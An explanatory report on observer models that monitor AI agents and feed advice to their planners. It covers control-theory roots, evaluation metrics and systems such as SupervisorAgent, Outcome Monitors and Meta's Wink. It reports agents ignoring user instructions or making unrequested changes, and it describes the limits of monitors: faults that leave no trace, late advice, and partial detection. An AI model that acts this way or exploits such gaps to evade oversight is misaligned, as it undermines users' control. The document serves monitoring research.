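# Observer models that monitor an AI agent and advise its planner: how they are built, how they fail and how reliable they are

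## What is an observer model?

An observer model monitors an AI agent as it works and reports what it finds to the part of the system that picks the agent's next action. The agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action, such as opening a file or running a command, and reading the result. The observer only reads the record of these actions and results, and sends back a label, a summary or advice. Engineers add observers because agents often fail in ways that a second reader could spot early, such as repeating a step that has already failed or drifting away from the user's instructions.

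Suppose a coding agent is fixing a bug. It opens a file called file1.cpp, reasons about the contents, and opens the file again. The file hasn't changed, so the tool returns the same text. The agent then opens it a third time. A second model monitoring the agent labels this as a loop, and a short note appears in the agent's context (the text the language model receives as input before each step) with an instruction to stop rereading the file and use the copy already in its history. If the agent never repeats the call, it has recovered from the loop. This example comes from *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents at Meta.

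### The agent loop

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), divides an agent into a language model and a harness, the ordinary code that builds the model's prompt, runs its tools and returns their results. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness has to supply the history again at every step. Anything the harness adds to that history, including a note, can influence what the model does.

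Write g for the goal. At step t the agent produces some reasoning rₜ and an action aₜ, and the environment returns a result oₜ. The time-ordered record of all this is the trajectory:

τₜ = (r₁, a₁, o₁, …, rₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

The planner is the part of the system that decides the next action, and it is often just the agent's main language model. Because a language model samples its output, the planner is best written as a probability distribution π over possible next actions. An observer O reads the goal and the trajectory and produces a message mₜ, which is empty unless some trigger (a rule that decides when the observer looks or speaks) has fired:

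mₜ = O(g, τₜ)

aₜ₊₁ ~ π( · | g, τₜ, mₜ)

Most of this subject concerns the second line, where the next action depends on the goal, the trajectory so far and the observer's message. In the example, τ₃ contains three identical calls, and m₃ is the note. The note is meant to make a fourth identical call less likely, but the planner can still ignore it.

Designs differ in where they put the observer's message. *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a monitor for coding agents, adds its guidance to the trajectory as a separate entry between steps. The message stays in the record and every later action depends on it, so a mistaken hint can do harm long after the step that prompted it. In *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (2026), a panel of judges reads the trajectory at each turn and writes a diagnostic report. A "coach" then decides whether to let the run pass, add a hint or reject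 the agent's attempt to finish. The agent receives any hint alongside the result of its latest tool call. This design separates diagnosing a problem from deciding whether to tell the agent about it, which are distinct decisions even when one model makes both.

A critic is an observer that returns only a judgement or a probability of failure, while an advisor is an observer that writes advice for a planner whose weights it cannot change. Neither has to be a large model. A few lines of code that count identical tool calls would have caught the loop over file1.cpp.

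### Reflection, judges, guards and dashboards

Self-reflection, in which an agent examines its own work, is the technique most similar to using an observer. An observer, however, has its own prompt and context, even if it runs on the same underlying model as the agent. There is some evidence that this separation matters. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measured a "blind spot", which is roughly the share of errors that a model can correct when they come from outside but leaves uncorrected in its own output. The blind spot was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Across fourteen open models, the average was 64.5%, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026).

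These figures are weaker evidence for a separate observer than they first appear. In the same work, appending the single word "Wait" cut the blind spot by 89.3%, which suggests that the models could find their errors but mostly lacked a prompt to look. A short reminder in the agent's own context might therefore do part of an observer's job. The tests also used models that are now well behind the best, and they used mathematics problems, which give a model far fewer chances to notice a mistake than a long agent run, where a command can fail or a test can break.

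An LLM judge is a language model that grades or labels a trajectory. When it grades a finished run, its verdict comes too late for the planner to use. The Meta study uses both an observer, which advises the planner during the run, and a judge, which afterwards reads the history, the intervention and the next fifteen steps to decide whether the misbehaviour stopped and the work moved forward. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that such a verdict establishes recovery within those fifteen steps, and that success on the whole task must be measured separately. The same model could fill both roles with nearly the same prompt, but the roles differ in when the output arrives and who receives it.

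A guard stops actions. For example, *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) gives the rule that an agent may not delete a resource unless the session record shows that the agent owns it. A runtime monitor can check each proposed action against the record so far and block any that the record does not justify. In the notation above, a guard filters aₜ₊₁ after the planner has produced it, whereas an observer supplies mₜ beforehand. The monitor of Wang and colleagues can do both. If it classifies an agent as on track or as having made only a minor slip, it lets the proposed step run and adds guidance for later. If it classifies the agent as stuck or about to make things worse, it discards the step, as a guard would, and has the agent produce another using the guidance. A refusal without a reason would give the planner very little information about what to do instead.

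Finally, a dashboard shows an agent's actions, errors and costs to people, but the planner receives nothing from it unless a person steps in. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) calls any mechanism that has information about a system but no control over it "spylike", and gives the example of a time traveller who isn't allowed to affect history.

### Where the idea comes from

The word "observer" is borrowed from control theory, where it has an exact meaning. A controller usually needs to know the full state of the machine it controls, and the sensors report only part of it. A robot may measure the positions of its joints, for instance, and not their velocities. Let x be the full state, u the control input and y the sensor readings, and suppose that the system is linear:

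dx/dt = Ax + Bu,  y = Cx

The observer runs a simulation of the same system and keeps an estimate x̂ of the state. It compares the readings it expected, Cx̂, with the readings that arrived, and uses the difference to correct the estimate:

dx̂/dt = Ax̂ + Bu + L(y − Cx̂)

Subtracting the second equation from the first cancels the input and gives de/dt = (A − LC)e, where e = x − x̂ is the error. If the designer chooses L so that every eigenvalue of A − LC has a negative real part, the error decays to zero from any starting value. For a cart with a sensor for position but not velocity, the gains L = (3, 2) give eigenvalues of −1 and −2, so the velocity estimate converges to the true velocity.

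IEEE's overview *Observers* traces observer theory to David Luenberger in 1964 and to Rudolf Kalman's work earlier that decade. Kalman's filter handles noise and returns a measure of its own uncertainty along with the estimate. The control engineers Franklin and Powell, cited in lecture notes from Purdue University, remarked that "estimator" would be a better name than "observer", which implies a direct measurement. This applies even more to language models, because a model that reads a trajectory and reports that the agent is stuck has inferred this from text and may be wrong.

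A suitable L exists only when every unstable motion of the system shows up in the measurements. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) calls this property detectability. No theorem of this kind covers agents, but an observer that reads only an agent's trajectory likewise cannot find a mistake that leaves no trace there.

The more important idea taken from control theory is the separation principle. Suppose the controller treats the estimate as the true state and applies u = −Kx̂. For a linear system, the eigenvalues of the combined system are then those of A − BK and those of A − LC. Engineers can therefore design the controller and the observer separately, and the combination will be stable if each part is. *Controller Design for Structured State-space Models via Contraction Theory* (2026) notes that the principle does not hold for nonlinear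 systems in general, though it can be proved for particular classes of them.

*Dual Control of Linear Systems from Bilinear Observations* (2026) studies systems in which the separation principle fails because the control input changes what the sensors can pick up. An input that looks good now may make later estimates worse, and a controller designed on the separation principle ignores this. Earlier work had found a case in which such a controller sits at a local maximum of the cost it should minimise. A language-model agent's actions also determine what the observer reads next, and the agent is far from linear. So there is no general reason to expect that attaching an accurate observer to a planner will improve the agent, and in at least one experiment an accurate predictor of failure sharply lowered an agent's success.

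Psychologists studying how people judge and direct their own memory arrived at a similar two-part scheme. Nelson and Narens divide thinking into an object-level, which does the work, and a meta-level, which holds a model of the object-level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object-level to the meta-level, and control is the flow back, which changes the work. Control by itself yields no information from the object-level, so a system that controls must also monitor.

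Nelson and Narens told college students to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, but the students later recalled only 49% of the items. The students may have misjudged what they had learned and so stopped studying too soon, though Nelson and Narens allow that motivation may also have played a part. AI researchers have since adopted the vocabulary, rather loosely. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, find that researchers often use "metacognition" for any model that reflects on its output and revises it.

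*The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) proposed that each element of a large computer system should have a manager that monitors it, analyses what it finds, plans a response and executes the plan, with all four steps drawing on shared knowledge. Kephart and Chess expected automated functions to collect information for human administrators at first, then advise them, and only later act on lower-level decisions themselves. The observers in this report also give advice, but to another machine instead of a human administrator.

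In 2022, robotics researchers built one of the first feedback loops based on a language model. The model planned from a running "inner monologue" of text describing whether the last action had succeeded, what the scene contained and what a person had said. This feedback significantly improved how well the robots completed instructions, with no extra training. Robot systems that use foundation models to monitor progress and revise decisions during execution have since become a research area, which *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys.

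After a failed attempt, the agent in *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) wrote a short account of what went wrong, which it was given at the start of the next attempt. On household tasks in a text-based simulator, it stopped to reflect if it had repeated the same action and received the same response for more than three cycles, or if it had taken more than 30 actions. It completed 130 of 134 tasks over a series of trials, while an agent that restarted without reflecting stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trial. The method depends on being able to reset the environment and try again, whereas an observer that gives advice during the run is meant for cases where the first attempt counts.

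### Precision, recall and calibration

One small table is enough to define the few statistics usually reported for observers. Suppose a critic reads 100 runs and gives a warning whenever it expects a run to fail. The planner does not receive the warnings, so they cannot change the outcomes.

| | Run fails | Run succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic warns | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Critic is silent | 4 | 72 | 76 |
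| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of warnings that are right, which is 16 of 24, or 67%. Recall is the share of failures that drew a warning, which is 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs that drew a warning, which is 8 of 80, or 10%. It is easily confused with the share of warnings that are wrong, which is 8 of 24, or 33%. Accuracy, the share of all runs that the critic got right, is 88%, only 8 points above the 80% that a critic would score if it never warned.

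Precision also depends on how often the agent fails. Suppose the same critic monitors a better agent, one that fails in only 5 of 100 runs, with recall still at 80% and the false-alarm rate still at 10%. On average, it will catch 4 failures and raise 9.5 false alarms, so precision drops to about 30% even though the critic is no worse than before.

Many critics give a score instead of a yes or no, and warn when the score is above a threshold that someone has to choose. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-alarm rate. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds as the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failing run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The critic in the table has an AUROC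 of 0.85 if it gives only two possible scores.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted event happens. The critic is well calibrated if it assigns a 67% chance of failure to the 24 runs it warns about and 5% to the other 76. If it assigns 99% and 50% instead, AUROC is still 0.85 because the ranking of the runs is the same, but the probabilities are badly wrong. A critic that gives every run a 20% chance of failure is perfectly calibrated on this table but doesn't separate risky runs from safe ones. Liu and colleagues draw the same distinction for a model's confidence in its own answers, between how well it separates right answers from wrong ones and how well it matches the actual rate of right answers. Which matters more depends on how the planner uses the number. A good ranking is enough to pick out the five riskiest runs for a closer look, but a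 planner that abandons its current approach whenever failure is more likely than not needs accurate probabilities.

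## What does an observer watch, and what does it tell the planner?

An engineer who adds an observer to an agent must choose when the observer runs, how much of the trajectory it reads, what kind of message it writes, and where the harness puts that message. Two observers that use the same model can differ in all four ways and have very different effects on the agent.

### Four design choices

The simplest trigger runs the observer at every step. The panel of judges for software agents described earlier works this way, which adds model calls to every turn the agent takes. Running the observer at a fixed interval takes less compute. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) runs one every five minutes on a simulated chemical plant. A rule can also start the observer after a specific event, such as an error or a repeated tool call. Rules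 take almost no compute to evaluate, but they miss any problem that nobody wrote a rule for. Some observers run alongside the agent so that it doesn't have to wait for them.

The view is the part of the trajectory that the observer reads. A window of the last few steps takes little compute to read, but it can leave out the user's instructions or an early mistake that explains the current one. The full trajectory includes everything, but it gets longer with every step. If an observer rereads the full trajectory at each of n steps, it reads n(n + 1)/2 steps in total, which is 820 for a run of 40 steps. With a window of five steps, it reads 190. When several agents share a task, the observer may also need all of their trajectories, because an agent that looks sensible on its own may be repeating work another agent has already done.

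An observer's messages range from a single label to a complete rewrite of what the agent sees. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes Minitap, a phone-control agent whose typing tool reads each text field back and adds a label such as MATCH or MISMATCH. A label is easy to check, but the planner must work out how to respond. In 387 checks, the tool reported 14 mismatches, and the agent then entered matching text after only two of them, though some of the others may have been harmless. A hint suggests a next step. An observer can also rewrite a tool result, for example by cutting a long web page down to the relevant part, or compile a record of the current state with the same fields every time.

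Finally, the harness can append the message mₜ to the tool result oₜ or replace the result with the message. Appending lets the planner compare the two. Replacing leaves the planner with only mₜ, so it loses anything the observer left out unless the agent calls the tool again. The harness can also keep the message in the history or delete it after one step. Deleting it limits the damage from a wrong hint, but the agent may return to its old mistake once a good hint is gone.

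### SupervisorAgent

In *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) built an observer called SupervisorAgent. The event that triggers it determines what it sees, what message it sends and where that message goes. They tested it mainly on Smolagent, an open-source framework in which a manager agent assigns sub-tasks to other agents, such as a search agent. Their main benchmark was GAIA, whose questions for general assistants often require browsing the web, reading files and running code.

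After every step, the harness passes the agent's reasoning, tool calls, results and any error to a filter. The filter is ordinary code and makes no model calls. With the settings for GAIA, it applies these tests in order and stops at the first that succeeds:

1. Did the step produce an error?
2. Is the number of steps so far a multiple of eight, or are the last five tool calls identical?
3. Is the tool result longer than 3,000 characters?

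If none of the three tests is met, the agent continues without supervision. The periodic check in the second test runs whether or not anything has gone wrong. The test for identical calls allows some repetition, and would not have caught the coding agent that opened file1.cpp three times. The order of the tests also matters, because if a very long result arrives on the eighth step, the supervisor reviews the agent's strategy and leaves the result at full length.

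When a test succeeds, a language model takes over. Its standard view is a tuple of five elements:

W = (N, Q_g, Q_l, T_l, S)

The supervisor receives the name of the agent under review (N), the overall task (Q_g), the agent's own sub-task (Q_l), a trace of the agent's recent actions with summaries of their results (T_l), and a summary of the latest step (S). To judge whether an agent is working inefficiently, it also receives the trace of all agents' interactions (T_g).

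The supervisor model then chooses from up to four actions, depending on the trigger. "Approve" changes nothing. "Provide guidance" appends a hint to the tool result. "Correct observation" replaces the result with a new version, headed by a note that the supervisor has changed it. "Run verification" sends a question to a separate agent with its own tools and appends the findings.

| Trigger | What the supervisor model reads | Permitted actions |
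|---|---|---|
| Error | W | Provide guidance, correct observation, run verification |
| Eighth step or identical calls | W and T_g | Approve, provide guidance |
| Long result | The result only | Correct observation |

The supervisor has to intervene after an error, even if the agent would have recovered by itself, although the filter skips some known tool failures that the agent can handle. For possible inefficiency, the supervisor may choose not to intervene. Lin and colleagues have it compare the effort of finishing by the current route with the effort of starting again on a better one. An agent on page 10 of a 13-page table, for example, should usually keep going. The harness allows at most two hints per sub-task, so the supervisor can't get stuck repeating hints to an agent that ignores them.

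In one special case, when a sub-agent delivers its final report, the supervisor condenses the report for the manager and does have access to the manager's request.

Lin and colleagues illustrate the system with a GAIA question about a photograph of dogs in harnesses. The agent has to identify the harness maker, find a story posted on its website on 8 December 2022, and name the meat mentioned in it. In the supervised run, the search agent was paging through an 82-page blog when the supervisor told it to search by date instead. At a later check, the supervisor approved the agent's behaviour. It also condensed the agent's report, which gave the answer as bacon, from 47,902 characters to 1,438. Without the supervisor, the system sent out three search agents in turn and gave up. But those agents were searching for stories from RC Pets, while the supervised agent was on the website of a different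 maker, Ruffwear, so the hint to search by date can't explain the whole difference between the two runs.

### Fewer tokens, about the same success

On GAIA, the supervisor cut average tokens per task by 29.68% and left accuracy at 50.91%. Lin and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for both the agents and the supervisor. Their percentages correspond to 165 tasks, which gives the following counts.

| GAIA level | Tasks | Solved without supervisor | Solved with supervisor | Change in tokens |
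|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 53 | 33 | 33 | −13.48% |
| 2 | 86 | 46 | 44 | −34.64% |
| 3 (hardest) | 26 | 5 | 7 | −29.23% |
| All | 165 | 84 | 84 | −29.68% |

The drop on Level 2 from 53.49% to 51.16% is a difference of two tasks, as is the rise on Level 3 from 19.23% to 26.92%. There must have been at least two disruptions on Level 2 and two recoveries on Level 3, and there could have been many more of each that cancelled out. Some tasks' outcomes would also have differed if Lin and colleagues had run the same system twice. With 165 tasks, the experiment can't rule out a real change of several percentage points in either direction. The token saving is much larger and appears at every level.

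The other benchmarks, where a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, played both roles, show the same pattern of modest savings and very small changes in accuracy. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 30.00% to 36.67%, which is two more problems out of 30. The gain was one problem out of 164 on the programming benchmark HumanEval, with 23.74% fewer tokens, and seven out of 600 on a set of arithmetic problems. Accuracy fell from 85.68% to 84.43% on MBPP, another set of programming problems, and the score on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, fell from 81.08 to 79.80.

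Lin and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and ran GAIA again to see which mattered. The full system solved 84 tasks, compared with 82 without the shortening of long results, 80 without guidance and 79 without error correction. They conclude that correction and guidance are necessary for accuracy. The ordering is plausible, but gaps of four or five tasks are small enough to be chance. The effect on cost is clearer. Shortening results accounts for almost half of the saving, which fell from 29.68% to 15.96% without it. Removing error correction increased the saving to 32.88%.

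The savings already include the supervisor's own token use, which averaged 15.45% of the tokens used by the supervised system. On GAIA this was about 57,000 of 371,000 tokens per task. The supervisor also increased the average task time by 37%, from 234 seconds to 321. Nearly all of the increase came from rewriting long results, and with that function switched off, a task took 236 seconds. The full supervisor may still suit users who pay by the token and can wait longer for an answer.

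Lin and colleagues also looked at the ten tasks at each level that used the most tokens. On these 30 tasks, the supervisor halved token use, and the number solved rose from 12 to 14. If they selected the tasks by the token counts of the unsupervised runs, part of the halving is an artefact, because a task picked for one unusually long run will tend to use fewer tokens the next time, with or without a supervisor.

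Whether an observer saves tokens also depends on how wasteful the agent was without it. AWorld, another agent framework, used only about 155,000 tokens per task without an observer on the same kind of subset, a ninth of Smolagent's consumption. Adding the supervisor increased this by 45%, to 224,000, and raised the number of tasks solved from 7 to 11 out of 30. Lin and colleagues report a 36.54% saving relative to a version of AWorld that has its own fact-checking agent, which used 354,000 tokens per task and solved 9 tasks. The trigger was also different, since AWorld's prompt required the agent to call the supervisor itself while gathering information and reviewing its reasoning.

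### When a cleaner result is a worse one

When a tool result exceeds 3,000 characters, the supervisor model rewrites it to make it shorter. This function saves the most tokens, but it is also the one that can destroy information. Lin and colleagues don't show the model the agent's goal, because they want it to preserve anything that could be useful for any task. They also tell it in the prompt that losing an important detail is worse than compressing too little. For a web page, the model removes scripts, comments and styling attributes, but keeps links, labels and all the text inside the tags.

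Even so, they found that aggressive cleaning could harm the agent, because seemingly useless material, such as a web page's structure or a marker that the text had been cut off, guided its next action. Without a truncation marker, for example, an agent may treat the answer as missing from the page when it is in the part that was cut off. The nesting of elements in a page can also show which number belongs to which row of a table.

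Lin and colleagues don't quantify this effect. They suggest that over-compression caused the small losses on some benchmarks, such as the 1.28 points on DROP, but they did not test this by running those benchmarks without compression. On GAIA, the system solved two more tasks with compression than without it, so any harm there was small or offset by other benefits. Performance also changed little when they varied the length threshold, with slight peaks at 1,000 and 5,000 characters. The risk is probably greatest for extremely long results. In another framework, OAgents, a single result could exceed 200,000 characters, and Lin and colleagues warn that the supervisor may then omit or invent critical details. They raised the threshold to 10,000 characters for OAgents because long results are normal there.

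*Observational Memory* (Barnes, 2026) describes a system made by Mastra, a company that develops tools for building agents. A model called the Observer converts old messages into short notes with dates and priorities, and the notes then replace the messages in the agent's context. By default, this happens whenever the unprocessed messages reach 30,000 tokens (Barnes, 2026, *Announcing Observational Memory*). A second model, the Reflector, condenses the notes when they reach 40,000 tokens.

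The Observer's prompt, which Mastra publishes with its code, begins with an instruction to distinguish what users assert from what they ask. "I work at Acme Corp" becomes a note that the user stated this, while a request for help becomes a note that the user asked for it. These notes are the agent's only record of past interactions. If a user asks whether a server is down and the Observer writes that it is down, the agent will plan as if that were true, with no original message to check it against. The prompt also instructs the Observer to mark completed work explicitly, so that the agent doesn't repeat it.

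Replacing the messages with notes seems to help with recall, at least for older models. On LongMemEval, which tests memory across about 50 conversations per question, GPT-4o scored 84.23% with the notes and 60.20% with the full conversations in its context. Mastra's *Research* page gives newer scores on the BEAM benchmark, from October 2026, of 83.3% at 100,000 tokens and 80.6% at a million. These are the company's own results for the whole system, so they don't show how much separating assertions from questions helps. They also measure whether a model can answer questions about the past, which is only part of what an agent needs to choose its next action well.

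### Observers that don't use a model

SupervisorAgent uses fixed rules to decide when to look and a language model to decide what to do. Minitap's loop detector uses rules for both. It represents each screen of the phone by a hash, a short code computed from the open app and the contents and settings of every element on the screen, leaving out things like the clock. It then records each transition from one screen to another along with the action that caused it. The detector fires in any of three cases:

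- the same action on the same screen occurs at least three times in the last 12 transitions;
- three actions in a row leave the screen unchanged;
- the last eight transitions involve no more than two different screens.

The detector first adds a warning, with the evidence, to the planner's input. If it fires again before the agent reaches a new screen, it goes beyond advising and marks the current sub-goal as failed, which forces the system to write a new plan.

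An observer's value depends on which errors the rest of the system still makes. The loop detector seems well designed, but it made no measurable difference to success. Favreau and colleagues ran 90 tasks twice with the full system and twice without the detector. Success was 79.4% with it and 80.0% without it, a difference of one run in 180. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of removing it runs from −5.0 to +6.1 points. One reason is that the detector rarely fired. In 232 runs of the full system it fired 43 times, in only 22 runs, so it couldn't have changed the result of more than about 9% of them. Loops had caused 20 of 105 failures in an earlier, simpler agent. But the full system divides the work among several models, and its planner is also instructed to review its history for repeated failures and change strategy. These differences may have prevented most loops before the detector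 could find them.

Rosenthal's observer monitors a distillation column but doesn't look for errors. The column separates a liquid mixture into two products, one drawn from the top and the other from the bottom. Every five minutes, ordinary code collects the purity of both products, the control settings, the accumulated error and the condition of the incoming mixture, and arranges them in a structured prompt. A language model uses this record to set a purity target for each product. Conventional controllers then work to reach those targets.

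Such an observer can't hallucinate, and in the simulation it had exact readings, but the planner still misread them. When the flow into the column rose by 20% under one set of operating conditions, the purity of the products drifted away from the operator's specification. In 6 of 10 runs, the planner took the disturbed state as its new target, and so followed the drift instead of correcting it. Rosenthal traced this to an ambiguity in the planner's instructions, which were to minimise an error but didn't define the target from which to measure it. One additional instruction reduced the number of such runs from 6 to 0 out of 10, and the median error from 6.40 to 0.126. Under a second set of conditions, the number fell from 5 to 0. The samples are small and come from one model, but the effect is large.

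### Flagging silent failures and leaving recovery to the agent

When a tool call times out, the agent gets an error and can try something else. A silent failure is harder to notice, because the tool returns wrong data in the expected format, such as a negative price or an old error page instead of an article. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) presents an observer for these failures that makes no model calls and never overrides the agent.

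The monitor checks each tool result against a "contract", a set of properties that results from that tool should have. Panthi and Abdelfattah extracted most of these properties automatically from records of runs without faults. If a field was present in every clean result, the contract requires it. If a number appeared at least three times and was always positive, the contract requires a positive number. Other rules cover the permitted values of a category, the order of two dates, and pairs of numbers that always satisfy the same linear equation. For ToolMaze, a benchmark of multi-step tool use, 400 clean workflows yielded 15,041 properties in under two seconds. Panthi and Abdelfattah never checked a workflow against a contract built from that workflow's own records.

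If a result violates its contract, the monitor leaves the result as it is and appends a "receipt". This states which property failed and lists tools that the agent could use to recover. Let k be the tool that returned the suspect result, Subs(k) its substitutes according to the public documentation, and T the tools available to the agent. The list is then

R = {k} ∪ (Subs(k) ∩ T)

so the agent can call the same tool again or try an alternative. It can also ignore the receipt. In about half of cases (48.6%), the agent switched to a listed substitute, and in another 14.0% it retried the original tool.

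Panthi and Abdelfattah inserted silent faults into 80 difficult ToolMaze workflows and ran each with four models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, with and without a monitor. The agents completed 35 of 320 runs (10.9%) without the monitor and 90 (28.1%) with it. Of the runs that failed without the monitor, 62 succeeded with it, while 7 that had succeeded without it failed. A fifth model, MiniMax M3, completed 5 of 80 runs without the monitor and 20 with it. The monitor still helped when two of the models were allowed to reason at length before acting, and it helped even though all runs included a standing instruction to inspect unexpected tool results.

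For anyone designing an observer's messages, the most useful finding is that agents in a set of controlled tests benefited mainly from learning what else they could try. Each test changed one part of the receipt. Without the list of recovery tools, the warning had no measurable effect on completion. Restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 percentage points, or 13 of 114 runs. A general caution with the list did about as well as a precise description of what was wrong, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more, so a precise diagnosis may still help. The finding fits the results from Minitap, where mismatch labels reported a problem without suggesting a remedy and seldom led to a successful correction.

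The monitor also compared well with an observer based on a language model. In a separate test, Panthi and Abdelfattah adapted a published design in which a reviewer model criticises each tool call before the agent makes it, for up to five rounds. The reviewer raised completion by 3.75 points and costs by 498%, while receipts raised completion by 15 points and costs by 7%. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the reviewer, which used a different model from the original design and had to judge calls before any faulty result came back.

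How much the monitor helps depends heavily on the fault. In τ-bench, a simulated shop, one fault gave orders an impossible status. With the monitor, the agent completed 20 of 50 tasks instead of 6, with no disruptions. Another fault made the payment disagree with the prices of the items. The agent completed 35 of 50 tasks both with and without the monitor, with nine recoveries and nine disruptions. Most of these tasks could succeed despite the wrong number, so there was less to gain. In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks, the monitor fired in all 32 faulty runs, and the agent completed 25 of them, the same number as without it.

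Detection also has limits. Panthi and Abdelfattah designed the faults for τ-bench and AppWorld so that contracts could express them. For a harder test, they took faults from a published catalogue of real incidents. The person who wrote these faults had not seen what kinds of property the contracts covered, and the monitor caught only about 46% of them. A rule can detect an invalid value, such as a negative price, but it can't tell whether a well-formed sentence is false. In one breakdown, the monitor found 25 of 30 faults in structured values but only 6 of 27 in plausible-looking text.

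False alarms are the remaining concern. In 114 pairs of runs without faults, the monitor issued 16 unnecessary receipts. The agent completed 74 runs in both conditions, with five recoveries and five disruptions, so the average effect was zero, with a 95% confidence interval of −5.26 to +5.26 points. Whether this matters depends on how common faults are. If a share p of tasks contains a fault, the expected change in completion is

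p × (effect on faulty runs) + (1 − p) × (effect on clean runs)

ToolMaze's best estimates are that the monitor adds 17.2 points on faulty runs and has no effect on clean ones, so on average it does no harm at any fault rate. At the unfavourable ends of both confidence intervals, it adds 11.25 points on faulty runs and loses 5.26 on clean ones, so it helps on average only if more than 32% of tasks have silent faults. Few real deployments are likely to have that many. The monitor fired on 0.80% of 53,078 recorded responses from public tools, and some of those alarms may have been false. When faults are this rare, whether the monitor helps depends mostly on whether its effect on clean runs is really close to zero.

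## Can an observer run beside a working agent without slowing it?

If an agent must wait for its observer, every check makes the task take longer. The supervisor built by Lin and colleagues lengthened the average task by 37%. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a verifier checked each action that would change a customer's records, and calls that passed took a median of 7.9 seconds to return a result. A smaller verifier model cut this to 2.6 seconds. An observer that paused a coding agent for 7.9 seconds at every fifth step would add about a minute to a 40-step run.

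Meta's observer, Wink, runs while the agent works, so the agent doesn't have to wait for it. Wink monitors a coding agent that thousands of Meta's developers use in their code editor, and is one of the few observers with results from real work instead of benchmarks.

### What Wink looks for

Developers at Meta can mark the agent's work with a "Like" or "Dislike". Nanda and colleagues read through hundreds of trajectories, concentrating on the disliked ones, and sorted the problems into three classes:

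- **Specification drift:** the agent fails to follow the user's instructions, or makes changes that nobody requested.
- **Reasoning problems:** the agent gets stuck in a loop, for example by making the same or a similar tool call three or more times in a row.
- **Tool-call failures:** the agent keeps calling tools with wrong arguments, calls tools that don't exist, or ignores the errors that come back.

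To find out how common these were, they ran LLM classifiers over about 42,900 trajectories from five weeks of ordinary use.

| Misbehaviour | Trajectories flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 6,827 | 15.95% |
| Unrequested changes | 2,833 | 6.62% |
| Infinite loops | 2,232 | 5.21% |
| Tool-call failures | 6,001 | 14.02% |
| At least one of these | 12,499 | 29.2% |

The first four rows add up to more than the last because one trajectory can misbehave in several ways. The 29% total is a rough estimate. Nanda and colleagues required at least 80% precision from their classifiers, so up to a fifth of the flags could be wrong. They don't report recall, so the number of missed cases is unknown.

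Better models do not remove all of these problems. The agent failed to follow instructions in 13.19% of trajectories when it ran on Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 18.69% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. But loops were more common with Opus (3.59% against 2.18%), and tool-call failures stayed at about 11%. Developers may have given the two models different kinds of task, which would affect the comparison. Both models are also about a year old, and current ones could have quite different rates.

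### How the observer avoids blocking the agent

Every k steps, the harness sends the trajectory so far to the observer and lets the agent continue. The observer identifies which of the misbehaviours, if any, the trajectory contains. It then uses stored instructions to write guidance in plain text, mostly a list of things to do and not to do. After each agent action, the harness checks whether a reply has arrived. If one has, the harness inserts the guidance into the conversation between "system-reminder" tags. The agent's model receives the reminder, but the developer never sees it.

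In one case, a developer asked the agent to review some code with a particular tool in "thorough" mode. The agent instead began collecting the changes and reading the code itself. It then received a reminder that it had departed from the instructions, along with the correct tool call, which it made.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a similar option. Users can attach scripts called hooks to events such as a file edit, and by default the agent waits for each hook to finish. If a user sets a hook to run in the background, the agent keeps working, and the model receives the hook's output on the next turn without the user seeing it. A background hook can't block an action, because the action is already complete.

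### Advice that arrives late

The same limit applies to Wink. Suppose the observer receives the trajectory at step t, and the agent completes s more steps before the reply arrives. In the notation used earlier, the next action is then

aₜ₊ₛ₊₁ ~ π( · | g, τₜ₊ₛ, mₜ)

If the agent completes s steps while the observer works, the planner is at step t + s when it receives advice based only on the steps up to t. The interval between inspections adds to the delay. If the observer runs every five steps and the agent completes two steps while the observer works, an error at step 6 goes unread until step 10, and the reminder arrives after step 12. On average, advice would arrive four steps after the error. Advice about a loop would take longer, because a loop only becomes recognisable after several repetitions.

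By the time an observer's advice arrives, the agent may have corrected itself. Nanda and colleagues noticed that this made the delayed guidance redundant in some runs. *When to Intervene?* (2026) cites their observation in arguing that an observer should first assess whether an error will resolve itself. Wang and colleagues worry that a severe error could grow into an unrecoverable failure before the inspection finishes. They also object to inspecting at a fixed interval, since an agent in trouble gets no more attention than one that is doing well. The agent may also have finished its work by the time the advice is ready. When Claude Code runs without a user present, it kills any background hook that is still running when the session ends.

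Developers of guards face the same choice. By default, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents checks the user's input while the agent runs. This saves time, but the agent may already have used tokens or run tools by the time a check fails. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends a blocking check when the cost or risk of starting the agent is too high. By that reasoning, an observer like Wink is much better suited to catching errors that waste effort, such as rereading a file, than errors that can't be undone, such as deleting a file.

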